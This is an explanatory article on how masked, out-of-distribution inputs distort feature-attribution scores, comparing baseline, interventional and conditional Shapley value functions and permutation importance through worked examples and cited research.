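# How masked inputs outside the training distribution distort explanations of AI models

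## How hiding inputs produces explanation scores

An attribution is a score for how much one input contributed to a machine-learning model's prediction. The inputs may be the fields of a loan application, the words of a sentence or the pixels of a photograph. A bank might use attributions to tell a rejected applicant whether income or existing debt weighed more, and a safety researcher might use them to find the words in a prompt that led a language model to give a harmful answer. Large models are too complicated for anyone to read attributions directly from their internals, so many methods use experiments instead. They hide some of the inputs, which researchers call masking, then run the model again and record how much the output changes.

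Most models cannot run on a partial input, so masking requires filling the gap with something, and the filled-in example may be unlike anything in the model's training data. The model still returns a number, but researchers have long disputed whether that number can be used to learn anything about how the model works on ordinary inputs.

The dispute affects a large part of the field. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 explanation methods, including the popular SHAP and LIME, work by simulating the removal of inputs. Three choices define each method: how to remove an input, which output to measure (such as the prediction or its error), and how to combine the results into a score. Covert and colleagues also point out that the idea is an old one, John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares a case where an effect occurs with a case that lacks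 just one circumstance.

### Masking and the value function

Let f be a model that takes d inputs, x = (x₁, …, x_d), and returns one number. For example, f might score how favourable a review is, and x might be the three-word review "It never fails". We leave a set S of words visible and mask the rest. A value function v(S) gives the model's "prediction" when only the inputs in S are known. It equals f(x) when every word is visible, and when none is, it is the baseline from which explanation scores are measured. There are 2ᵈ possible sets S, so this review has eight.

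The model f alone does not determine v, because if "never" is hidden, f still needs some input in its place. One option is a baseline, a fixed value such as zero, a black patch or a special mask token. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the usual reference points: all zeros, the population average, a random training example, or something suited to the material, such as a blurred copy of an image. Other value functions average the model's output over many replacements, drawn either without regard to the visible inputs (interventional) or from cases that share the visible inputs' values (conditional). Sarpong and Commey consider the choice of how to replace hidden inputs often the most consequential modelling choice behind a score.

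None of these fills is equivalent to removing the input. *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (2026) demonstrates this with sound, using experiments that replaced an entire audio clip with different fill signals. Each fill produced its own distinct profile of sound classes, whereas a neutral fill should have given the classifier nothing to detect. The output for a masked input is therefore always a joint response to the remaining input and the fill.

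### From single scores to interaction scores

The simplest attribution masks one input at a time:

score of i = f(x) − f(x with input i masked)

*Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using BERT, a language model, after further training to judge film reviews. The model rated the sentiment of "Her acting never fails to impress" at +0.98. Masking "never" lowered the rating to −0.96, so the word's one-at-a-time score is 1.94. That score doesn't show that the effect of "never" depends on "fails". Each word counts as strongly negative alone, but their combination makes the rating positive.

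A smaller version, with invented numbers, is easy to work by hand. In "It never fails", the word "It" is always visible, and only "never" and "fails" can be masked. The last column gives the interaction score m(S), derived below.

| Visible words | v(S) | m(S) |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| "never" | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| "fails" | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| both | 0.8 | 1.8 |

Masking "never" lowers the output from 0.8 to −0.6, which gives the word a score of 1.4. Masking "fails" lowers it to −0.4, for a score of 1.2. The scores add up to 2.6, although revealing both words raises the output by only 0.8, because each score includes the full effect of the two words' interaction.

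The Shapley value removes the double counting. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in the early 1950s as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. Start with every input hidden and reveal them one by one in some order, noting how much v changes as each arrives. The Shapley value φᵢ of input i is its average contribution over all d! orders:

φᵢ = (1/d!) Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

The sum runs over the orders, and P is the set of inputs that come before i in a given order. With two words, there are two orders. If "never" comes first, it contributes −0.4, and if it comes second, it contributes 0.8 − (−0.6) = 1.4, for an average of 0.5. The same calculation gives "fails" an average of 0.3, and now the scores add up to 0.8.

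The Shapley value is appealing partly because it is the only rule that meets four reasonable conditions, which Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021) set out in *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*. The scores sum to the total. Two inputs that always add the same amount get the same score. An input that never adds anything gets zero. When two value functions are added together, their scores are added too. But all four conditions apply to the value function v, not to the model f, so they guarantee a fair division of whatever v contains, including any effects of the fill.

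Like any score for single words, the Shapley values 0.5 and 0.3 also conceal that both words are negative alone. An interaction score brings this out by measuring what a group contributes jointly, beyond its members and smaller subgroups. The standard choice is the Möbius transform, which game theorists know as the Harsanyi dividend:

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S

Here |S| is the number of inputs in S. For two inputs, *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) gives the joint term as the output with both visible, minus the two outputs with one visible, plus the output with neither. In the example that is 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0 = 1.8. Conversely, v(T) is the sum of m(S) over all subsets S of T. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) describes m(S) as the pure contribution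 of the group S, the part that cannot be attributed to any subgroup.

The Shapley value has a simple form in these terms:

φᵢ = Σ m(S)/|S|, summed over all sets S that contain i

To see why, suppose we reveal the inputs in some order. v(T) is the sum of m(S) over every group S inside T, so m(S) enters the total when the last member of S appears, and that member gets all of it. Over all the orders, each member of S comes last equally often, so each gets an equal share on average. "Never" gets −0.4 plus half of 1.8, which is 0.5, and "fails" gets −0.6 plus the other half, which is 0.3. The one-at-a-time score instead gives every member all of m(S).

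A full transform needs 2ᵈ runs of the model for d inputs, which is impractical for a long prompt, but most terms tend to be small. In three models with about 20 inputs each, Kang and colleagues found that a few thousand of the roughly one million terms were enough to reproduce the masked outputs almost perfectly. Researchers now apply the transform to large language models too. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) uses it to rebuild a model's output for any choice of masked words.

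All of this arithmetic assumes that the masked outputs are reliable. Suppose a different mask token would have changed the output for "It [mask] fails" from −0.6 to −0.1 without changing the other three outputs. The model's output for the actual review would still be 0.8, but the Shapley value of "never" would fall to 0.25 and that of "fails" would rise to 0.55, so "fails" would now score higher than "never".

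### Combinations outside the training data

How much a masked output can be trusted depends on where the masked input lies relative to the training distribution, which is the probability distribution the training examples come from. The support of this distribution is the set of input combinations that can occur under it. An input is out-of-distribution if it lies outside the support or is very improbable.

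Masking easily produces cases like Mase and colleagues' example of a birth date that falls after a graduation date. Suppose a loan applicant was born in 1962 and graduated in 1985. If the birth year is hidden and replaced with 1990 from another applicant's file, the model receives a person who graduated five years before being born. Each date is unremarkable alone, so checking one field at a time would not catch the problem. No training example constrained the model's output for the two dates together. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that drawing values for hidden inputs without regard to the visible ones frequently produces such combinations.

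Nor does a combination have to be impossible to be far from the data. Consider two inputs, X₁ and X₂, each following a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), with a correlation of 0.9 between them. They might be two measures of a borrower's wealth, rescaled. The conditional formula for normal variables, which Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use in their experiments, says what a known X₁ implies about X₂:

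X₂ given X₁ = x₁ is normal, with mean 0.9x₁ and variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19

The standard deviation is the square root of 0.19, about 0.44. So when X₁ is 2, X₂ has a mean of 1.8 and lies between about 0.95 and 2.65 in 95% of cases. An X₂ value of −2 is common enough overall, but when X₁ is 2 it is almost nine standard deviations below the mean. The probability density at (2, −2) is some 3 × 10¹⁶ times lower than at (2, 2), whereas the two densities would be equal if the inputs were independent. The point (2, −2) is still inside the support, because a normal distribution has some density at every point of the plane. But no realistic dataset would contain it, so the definition of out-of-distribution has to include very improbable points as well as impossible ones.

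Even the mildest baseline has this problem. Zero is both the average and the most likely value of X₂. But if zero replaces a hidden X₂ when X₁ is 2, the model receives (2, 0). Among real cases with X₁ = 2, X₂ is zero or lower only about twice in 100,000.

### Agreement and validity

In August 2026, the company Guide Labs published *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues), a report on a language model whose training includes masked text. The report gives two conditions for a masking score to be faithful to the model. Both are relative to a stated family of changes, such as replacing a word with the mask token.

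Agreement means that the scores predict how much a change to the input will affect the output. If Δ is the observed change in the output and Δ̂ is the change the scores imply, |Δ − Δ̂| must not exceed a chosen tolerance. Validity means that the developers trained the model on inputs changed in this way, or explicitly regularized it for them.

Agreement depends heavily on which changes are tested. In "It never fails", the one-at-a-time scores exactly predict the effect of masking either word alone, since they were computed from those masks, but they predict a drop of 2.6 for masking both words, where the real drop is 0.8. The Shapley values predict the joint drop correctly but give 0.5 for masking "never" alone, where the real drop is 1.4. The complete set of interaction scores predicts the output for every mask without error. It would do so for any model, even one that returned random numbers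 for masked text, because the Möbius transform only re-expresses the masked outputs as scores. Kang and colleagues measure faithfulness by how well their scores reproduce masked outputs, which tests agreement but not whether those outputs are meaningful.

A valid explanation score should reflect the role an input actually plays. Madsen and colleagues argue that when a method hides the input with zero vectors, random words or arbitrary masks, the score instead reflects how the model extrapolates.

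Some researchers do not require the inputs to be valid. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the true features of a person or object from the values entered into the program. Someone can enter a graduation date earlier than the birth date, for example, even though no real person could have both. The entered values cause the output, and an experimenter may set them freely, regardless of how the features are related in the real world. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, likewise favour interventional scores for a loan applicant who wants to know how the bank's model works, even though computing them can involve impossible data points. Mase and colleagues accept that anyone with full access to f can determine what it would have decided for any hypothetical applicant. They still object to using impossible applicants, and call the choice among definitions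 of importance "essentially a philosophical one".

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept that for a single trained model there is "no ambiguity about what causes a drop in model confidence", since replacing the inputs causes it. They object that people take an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data. For example, a BERT model might learn the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Masking the only word in an input always leaves the same lone mask token, which the dictionary never contained. The model's output for that token comes largely from its random starting weights and training settings, and this output is part of every score. Two copies of the model could therefore agree on every word in the dictionary but give the same word different scores.

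*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) turns this worry into the principle that the explanation of a realistic input should not depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic ones. Janzing and colleagues do not really answer this worry. They show that the program returns a certain number for a certain input, which no one disputes. Whether the model relies on "never" when it reads ordinary reviews is a separate question, and for that question it matters how the model produced its output for the masked review.

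Still, Guide Labs' validity requirement may be stricter than necessary. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that common techniques for changing a network's internal activations often push them away from their natural range. Some of these shifts are "harmless" because the later layers do not respond to them, while "pernicious" ones activate pathways that are otherwise dormant. A rule that allows only changes the model was trained on would exclude the harmless shifts along with the pernicious ones.

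## Three ways to fill in a hidden input, and the question each answers

Most masking methods use one of three value functions. Let x_S be the values of the visible inputs in the case being explained, and let X_H be the hidden inputs, treated as random variables drawn from the training distribution. E stands for an average.

- Baseline: v(S) = f(x_S, b_H), where b is a fixed input and b_H holds its values for the hidden inputs
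- Interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_H)]
- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_H) | X_S = x_S]

Suppose a loan applicant's income is visible and their debt is hidden. The baseline function might always enter a debt of zero. The interventional function enters the debts of randomly chosen applicants and averages the outputs. The conditional function does the same, but only with applicants who have that income.

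Baseline scores explain why the model's output differs from its output for the baseline b. Interventional scores concern the model's average output when someone sets certain entries and lets the rest vary randomly. Conditional scores concern the output an observer should expect when they know only the visible values.

"Interventional" can mean taking all the hidden values from one applicant's file or taking each from a different file. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives an example where the two procedures produce different results. Two inputs are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability, and the model multiplies them. Its average output is 0.5 if both values come from the same file, but 0.25 if they come from separate files. The formula above takes all the hidden values from the same file.

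Fumagalli and colleagues show that the value functions are sometimes equal. If the inputs are independent, knowing the visible values doesn't change the distribution of the hidden ones, so the interventional and conditional functions are equal. If the model is linear, its average output is its output at the average input, so the interventional function equals the baseline function with the mean as baseline, even when the inputs depend on one another. If the inputs to a linear model are also independent, all three functions are equal.

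Outside these cases the gap can be large. One example is a model that multiplies the earlier pair of standard normal inputs, which have a correlation of 0.9. With both inputs hidden, the interventional value is 0.9, the average of the product, whereas the mean baseline gives 0. At the point (1, 1), each input's Shapley value is 0.05 with interventional fills and 0.5 with the mean baseline.

### Credit for an input the model ignores

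The difference between interventional and conditional scores is easiest to see in a model that uses only one of its inputs. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, with the same correlated pair and the same point (1, 1).

| Visible inputs | Baseline (zero) | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of x₁** | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
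| **Shapley value of x₂** | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |

Only one value of v differs. Among cases with X₂ = 1, the average X₁ is 0.9, so revealing x₂ first raises the expected output from 0 to 0.9. Revealing it after x₁ adds nothing, so its average contribution is 0.45. An input the model does not use therefore gets almost half the credit. Its share is half the correlation, so it approaches one half as the two inputs become identical.

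The same thing happens with real data. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on survey records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index (BMI), so it could not affect the prediction. Its interventional score was therefore zero, but its conditional score was not. Including BMI among the inputs to explain also made the other inputs relatively less important, although the model had not changed.

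Sundararajan and Najmi consider such credit a defect. They call an input a dummy if changing it never changes the model's output, and they require every dummy to score zero. In their test, a linear model of diabetes progression used three of ten inputs, and the conditional method gave nonzero scores to the other seven. Part of that result comes from a crude estimate of the conditional distribution. Their basic method averages over patients who match the visible values exactly. When every value is unique, only one patient matches once the first input is revealed, so that input receives all the credit. Averaging over the orders in which inputs can be revealed then gives every input the same score. The problem would remain even with a perfect estimate, since the example above uses the exact conditional distribution.

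Conditional scores can also have a misleading sign. In another of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, the model is f = 100x + y, and the cases (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally likely. Raising y always raises the output, yet the conditional Shapley value of y is about 16.1 at (1, 0) and −7.9 at (1, 1). This happens because y = 0 occurs only together with x = 1, so knowing that y is 0 also tells us that x adds 100 to the output.

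One of their objections is weaker. They report that conditional scores for the sum of two models can differ from the sum of the two models' scores. In their example, y² and x are separate models at the point (5, 5), and each has only its own input on the list. The score for y is 13.25 in the combined model, but 22.5 and 0 in the separate models. If both inputs are on the list for every model, the separate scores for y become 11.25 and 2, which add up to 13.25. The difference therefore comes from the effect that Chen and colleagues found with BMI, that conditional scores depend on which inputs are on the list.

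The two papers draw opposite lessons for fairness audits. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that an auditor will wrongly conclude that a model uses a protected attribute. Chen and colleagues see a way to detect a model that depends on an excluded attribute through correlated inputs, though they note that ordinary correlation analysis can do this too. In both cases, a nonzero conditional score shows that the attribute helps predict the output, but not whether the model reads the attribute or why the two are related.

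### The argument for interventional scores

When Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017, they defined it with the conditional value function. Conditional averages are hard to compute, so they assumed independent inputs and used the interventional function as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional function is the right definition, and that trying to improve it by estimating conditional averages makes it worse.

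Their argument builds on the distinction between a person's true features and the entries in the program. Only the entries cause the output. To measure the effect of an entry, an experimenter has to set it. In his theory of causality, Judea Pearl writes this as do(X_S = x_S), to distinguish it from observing that X_S equals x_S.

Setting an entry cuts its link to the true feature. Suppose a clerk types an income of 50,000 into every application. The income entry now says nothing about the applicants, whose debts have the same distribution as before. The remaining entries therefore keep their usual joint distribution:

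E[output | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_H)]

This is the interventional value function. Observation instead averages the output over applicants who really earn 50,000. Their debts may differ from those of applicants in general, so the average combines the effect of the income entry with the effect of the debts that go with it. In the f = x₁ example, observing X₂ = 1 raises the expected output by 0.9, but the whole increase comes through the entry for x₁.

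The argument requires no theory of how income and debt affect each other in the world, only the causal knowledge that the entries determine the output, which is certain. It soundly answers the question of what the entries do. But it does not establish that everyone who asks for an explanation is asking that question, and it uses the model's output as is for any combination of entries.

The experiments in the paper add little support. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and took each input's weight times its distance from the mean, αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]), as the correct score. That expression is the interventional Shapley value of a linear model, so interventional scores were bound to come closer to it than conditional ones, as they did in simulations and on smartphone sensor data.

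### The argument for conditional scores

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) treated the independence assumption in SHAP as a source of error and estimated conditional distributions to get closer to the original definition. Janzing and colleagues reject this approach.

The best argument for that definition is a standard result, recalled in *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026), that the conditional average has the smallest mean squared error of all predictions that use only the visible inputs. In the f = x₁ example, the best guess of the output given only X₂ = 1 is 0.9, with a mean squared error of 0.19. The interventional value of 0 has an error of 1, because it does not use the information X₂ gives about X₁. If f is the best possible predictor of the real outcome, v(S) is the best prediction of that outcome from the visible inputs.

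*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), by Frye, Rowat and Feige, interprets the conditions behind the Shapley value to mean that two inputs deserve equal scores if they are "identically informative" about the prediction, and that an input deserves zero if it is completely disconnected from the output. By that standard, a score of 0.45 for x₂ is acceptable, because learning x₂ changes what one should expect the model to return. Chen and colleagues also credit Frye and colleagues with the objection to impossible data points, which conditional fills avoid if the estimated distribution is accurate.

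That condition is hard to meet because each set of visible inputs has its own conditional distribution to estimate, and errors in those estimates affect the scores. Even with perfect estimates, a conditional score measures how informative an input is, which can differ greatly from how much the model uses it.

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) seeks a compromise by changing the dummy condition. Its version requires a score of zero only if the input affects neither the model's output nor the probability density p of the data. In the example, x₂ affects the density, so it may get credit. But the scores add up to the change in f(x)p(x), the output multiplied by the density. A rejected applicant wants an explanation of f(x), and it is hard to see what they would learn from how f(x)p(x) is split among the inputs.

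### True to the model or true to the data

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian, Scheidegger and Friedler (2020) criticised both the interventional and the conditional approach to Shapley-based explanations. As Chen and colleagues summarise it, they argue that having two separate approaches creates an irreconcilable problem for the whole method. That would follow if attribution had to have a single meaning, but Chen and colleagues deny that it does. They call interventional scores "true to the model" and conditional scores "true to the data", and argue that the application should decide which to use.

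They support the proposal with two experiments. In the first, they trained a logistic regression on data from the lending site LendingClub to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them, in order, with their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This is a fair demonstration of what interventional scores are for, but hardly an independent test, because in a model that is linear in the log odds, an input's interventional score is exactly the change that results from setting it to its mean.

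The other experiment used gene activity in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. Chen and colleagues picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise, so they knew which genes caused the response. They then trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one input from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it spread credit to correlated genes that the lasso had dropped. That credit is useful to a biologist choosing genes to test, even though the model doesn't use those genes.

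Changing the model had much the same effect. Interventional scores recovered more of the true genes with an elastic net, a linear model that shares weight among correlated inputs, than with the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional scores took six hours. So a scientist interested in the data does not necessarily need conditional scores. Conditional scores also do not identify causes, since a gene can get a high score merely because it varies with a gene that matters.

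In *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023) object that conditional scores depend on both the model and the data. They propose splitting each score into two parts. The first is the effect of setting the input once the earlier inputs are known, and the second is the effect of what the input reveals about those still hidden. In the f = x₁ example, the 0.45 for x₂ falls entirely in the second part, which shows that the model does not use x₂.

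But the direct part for x₁ is 0.55, while its ordinary interventional score is 1. When x₂ comes first, the observer already expects an output of 0.9, so setting x₁ adds only 0.1. The split shows where the credit comes from, but finding the full effect of x₁ still requires the interventional calculation.

Some researchers use data-based scores because they have no access to the model. In *ExplainerPFN*, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) trained a system on synthetic datasets to estimate Shapley values from recorded inputs and predictions alone. They suggest using it to audit proprietary models, but accept that the records do not determine any particular model's scores. If x₁ and x₂ were always equal, the models f = x₁ and f = x₂ would produce identical records. Likewise, an auditor who had only a lender's records could not tell whether its model used race or a perfect stand-in for it.

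### Effects in the program and effects in the world

The word "interventional" is easy to misread because the intervention changes an entry in the program's input, while many people want to know what would happen if they changed something in their lives. Chen and colleagues don't clearly distinguish the two when they recommend interventional scores to applicants who want to know what they must change to get a loan. Setting the number of open bank accounts to its average changes no other entry, but a real applicant who closes several accounts may also change their credit history, their debts and their chance of repaying the loan.

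*Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard example of ice cream and drownings. A model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales will raise its prediction if someone raises the sales figure, even though banning ice cream would not prevent drownings.

They also prove when a change in the model's output reveals a cause in the world. The data must reflect the causal structure faithfully, and the model must reproduce the outcome's conditional probabilities exactly. No relevant variable may be missing, and no input may be an effect of the outcome. Under these conditions, switching an input changes the model's output on average if and only if that input is a direct cause of the outcome.

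The ice cream model fails because it does not include the weather as an input. Medical models often break the last condition because symptoms and test results are effects of the disease. Requiring an exact model is also a problem outside the support, where the data define no conditional probabilities for the model to reproduce. Even when every condition holds, a cause that acts only through another input gets zero.

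Conditional scores can lead to a similar mistake. Michiels and colleagues imagine the same model, f = x₁, in a court and in a hospital. In court, x₁ is a record of reoffending and x₂ is race, and they want the defendant to see that the model gives no direct weight to race. In the hospital, x₁ is a high heart rate and x₂ is obesity, and they want obesity to get credit because losing weight could lower the patient's heart rate and therefore the predicted risk of a heart attack. This justification depends on obesity causing the high heart rate, which a correlation cannot establish. Later in the paper, they acknowledge that conditional scores reflect association and explain that they use these scores because causal knowledge is often unavailable.

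*Causal Shapley Values* (2020), by Heskes and colleagues, applies the do-operation to the true features instead of the entries. In the f = x₁ example, the answer then depends on why the features are correlated:

- If X₂ causes X₁, setting X₂ to 1 moves X₁ to an average of 0.9, and x₂ gets 0.45.
- If X₁ causes X₂, setting X₂ does nothing to X₁, and x₂ gets zero.
- If a common cause produces both, x₂ again gets zero.

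The model and the joint distribution are the same in all three cases, so the patient cannot use either the interventional or the conditional function to find out what weight loss would do. Finding out requires knowledge of the causal structure.

### Scores in a causal context

Martin and Haufe's cc-Shapley (causal context Shapley) also uses causal knowledge, but it concerns the real outcome, such as whether a patient has diabetes, not a particular model's output. It is designed to stop conditional scores from suggesting false associations with that outcome.

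Their main example is a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test, against the doctor's instructions. Blood glucose G depends on carbohydrate intake C, on whether the patient has diabetes (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0), and on random noise U:

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

The probability of diabetes is 15%, regardless of breakfast. Yet conditional Shapley values give high carbohydrate intake (C) a negative score, as if a large breakfast protected against diabetes. With the paper's noise level, a glucose reading of 135 implies a 66% chance of diabetes if C is 60, but only about 3% if C is 85. The larger breakfast explains the high reading, so there is less reason to suspect diabetes. Statisticians call this collider bias, where two unrelated causes become associated once an observer knows their common effect.

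For an input Xⱼ and a set S of other inputs, cc-Shapley measures

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

and averages the result over sets S with the usual Shapley weights. The method observes the input it is scoring but sets the others, which are its context. A glucose value that someone has set by hand says nothing about breakfast or disease, so carbohydrate intake now gets a score of zero. Glucose keeps its credit, including the extra precision that comes from correcting for breakfast.

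In another simulation, conditional scores made a high BMI look protective against type 2 diabetes, and cc-Shapley reversed the sign of the BMI score. Martin and Haufe also tried the method on real protein measurements with a known causal graph. For two proteins, the conditional scores differed from the proteins' simple association with the target, while the cc-Shapley scores were closer to it. This is encouraging, but no one knows the correct scores for those data.

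The method requires a causal graph, which an expert often has to draw up. It also takes a lot of computation, because it fits two models for every combination of input and context. Its scores may not add up to the prediction.

The cc-Shapley method also does not settle how to explain a trained model. A program that correctly estimates the risk of diabetes from G and C must use C. At a glucose reading of 135, raising the entry for C from 60 to 85 cuts the program's output from 66% to 3%. Causal Shapley values for C are negative when applied to such a program, so Martin and Haufe say that they "falsely indicate a negative relevance." The negative score would be false as a claim about diabetes, but it correctly describes the program. An auditor who saw only the cc-Shapley score of zero would miss an input that can reverse the diagnosis.

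### Different estimands

As of 2026, researchers still disagree about which value function should be the default. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional form as standard and leaves the interventional one aside. But Gnasso (2026) notes in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for models built from decision trees, use interventional scores by default.

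Gnasso favours conditional scores for some purposes but calls the choice "not a settled matter". Conditional and interventional scores estimate different quantities. In Gnasso's simulation, the model is f = 2x₁ + x₃, and an unused input, x₂, has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. Gnasso measured each input's importance across the whole dataset by how much it reduces the squared error in predicting the model's output. The true conditional importance of x₂ is 1.28, and its true interventional importance is 0.

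Gnasso then drew 60 datasets of 500 cases each and tested whether x₂ mattered. The conditional test was significant in every dataset. The interventional test was significant in 5% of them, the false-alarm rate expected at that significance level. Both tests were right about their own estimand, so collecting more data would only make the two seemingly contradictory answers more certain.

The conditional importance was also harder to estimate. Gnasso's 95% confidence intervals contained the true conditional importance of x₂ in only 70% of the datasets. At a correlation of 0.9, larger samples did not correct the intervals. Gnasso recommends giving such closely related inputs a single joint score.

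Gnasso's otherwise careful paper wrongly describes the conditional result as a valid statement of "model-internal feature use". That result gives x₂ a score of 1.28, although the model never uses x₂.

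## What a model does with combinations it never saw

A model extrapolates when it is given a masked input far from its training data. Its output then depends on the type of model and the details of its training. Two models that are equally accurate on real cases can extrapolate very differently and so get different scores.

### Permutation importance

Much of the evidence comes from permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests (models that average the predictions of many decision trees). It scores an input across a whole dataset. To score income, for example, shuffle the income column so that applicants get one another's incomes, then run the model again:

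importance of j = average error with column j shuffled − average error with the original data

Shuffling is a form of masking with an interventional fill. Shuffling incomes preserves their distribution but breaks their link to the other features. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy status. If the data contain as many men as women, shuffling pregnancy status makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

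They measured the damage in a simulation with a known formula:

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise

Each input is uniform between 0 and 1, and the noise is small. All ten inputs are independent in one version, while x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9 in the other. Hooker and colleagues drew 2,000 cases, trained a linear regression, a random forest and a neural network with 20 hidden units, and ranked the inputs from 1 (least important) to 10. They averaged the ranks over 50 repetitions.

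The coefficients determine the correct ranks. The inputs x₁ to x₅ tie for ranks 4 to 8, so each should average 6, while x₉ should rank 9th and x₁₀ 10th. With independent inputs, all three models gave this order. With the correlation, the linear regression still did, but the forest and the network ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, and often above x₉. Ranking x₁ above x₉ is a large error because importance in the true formula is proportional to the squared coefficient, so x₉ should score 44% higher than x₁.

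More data did not always remove the error. In another test, Hooker and colleagues lowered the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8, which makes 4 the correct average rank, and used between 100 and 5,000 cases. Larger datasets removed the error when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong. With strong correlation, the average rank never fell below 5.

These are errors only if the score is meant to estimate an input's importance in the true formula. Hooker and colleagues adopt that aim and set aside the "model audit", which only describes a trained model. The scores accurately describe the forest, since shuffling x₁ does increase the forest's error by that much.

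### How each model fills the empty corners

The linear regression escapes for a reason that Hooker and colleagues state as a theorem. For a linear model fitted by least squares, the expected permutation importance of input j is

2 × (fitted coefficient of xⱼ)² × (variance of xⱼ)

Replacing xⱼ with another case's value changes the prediction by the coefficient times the difference between the two values, whatever the other inputs are. The squared difference between two random draws averages twice the variance. The remaining terms cancel because least squares leaves errors uncorrelated with the inputs. The correlation between x₁ and x₂ does not appear in the formula. Since the true relationship in the simulation is also linear, the fitted model extends correctly into regions without data.

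A simpler test shows that a forest extrapolates differently. Hooker and colleagues used the formula y = x₁ plus noise, with an irrelevant x₂ whose correlation with x₁ is 0.9. The training cases lie close to the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so almost none are near (0.95, 0.05).

A decision tree divides the space of inputs into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each. The rectangle covering the empty corner must stretch as far as the diagonal to contain any cases. If it stretches towards high x₂, it contains cases where both inputs are high, and the tree correctly predicts about 0.95. If it stretches towards low x₁, it contains cases where both are low, and the tree predicts about 0.05. Both kinds of tree occur because each split in a random forest is chosen from only a random selection of the inputs, so some trees split on x₂ as a stand-in for x₁.

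The forest averages these trees. If a quarter of them extrapolated wrongly to the corner, the forest would return about 0.73 there instead of 0.95. Shuffling x₂ would then change the prediction, and x₂ would appear important although the outcome doesn't depend on it.

This account does not fully explain the ten-input simulation, in which x₁ and x₂ have equal effects. At (0.95, 0.05) their true sum is 1, and the two kinds of tree would return about 1.9 and 0.1, which also average 1. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the rise in both scores needs a further explanation. They suggest that inputs that move together produce a stronger joint signal, so the trees split on them more often.

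Neural networks fail in a less regular way. Hooker and colleagues trained 100 networks on data from the simpler formula and found that the networks' outputs differed from each other much more in the empty corners than near the data. Squared error increases with deviations in either direction, so this variation also raises the importance scores.

But networks do not always fail. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeated the ten-input simulation with different software. Only the forest's scores for x₁ and x₂ rose, while the network's scores stayed close to those for independent inputs.

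### When extrapolation does little harm

Extrapolation matters less when the inputs depend only weakly on one another, because the data then includes combinations such as a high value of one input with a low value of another. For two standard normal inputs with a correlation of 0.25, the density at (2, −2) is about 8 times lower than at (2, 2). At a correlation of 0.9, it is about 3 × 10¹⁶ times lower.

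Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, measured extrapolation in forests by how far each shuffled case lies from the training cases that determine its prediction. Shuffling an input from a group of three with correlations of 0.75 moved cases significantly farther from those training cases than shuffling an independent input did. There was no clear difference for a group of three with correlations of 0.25.

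Their importance scores show the same pattern but are weaker evidence. Foote and Krizanc call a score inflated if it exceeds the conditional importance, which is computed with replacement values from cases where the other inputs have similar values. Conditional importance measures something different from ordinary permutation importance. Even for an exact linear formula with no extrapolation error, it would be only 36% of permutation importance in the first group, compared with 90% in the second.

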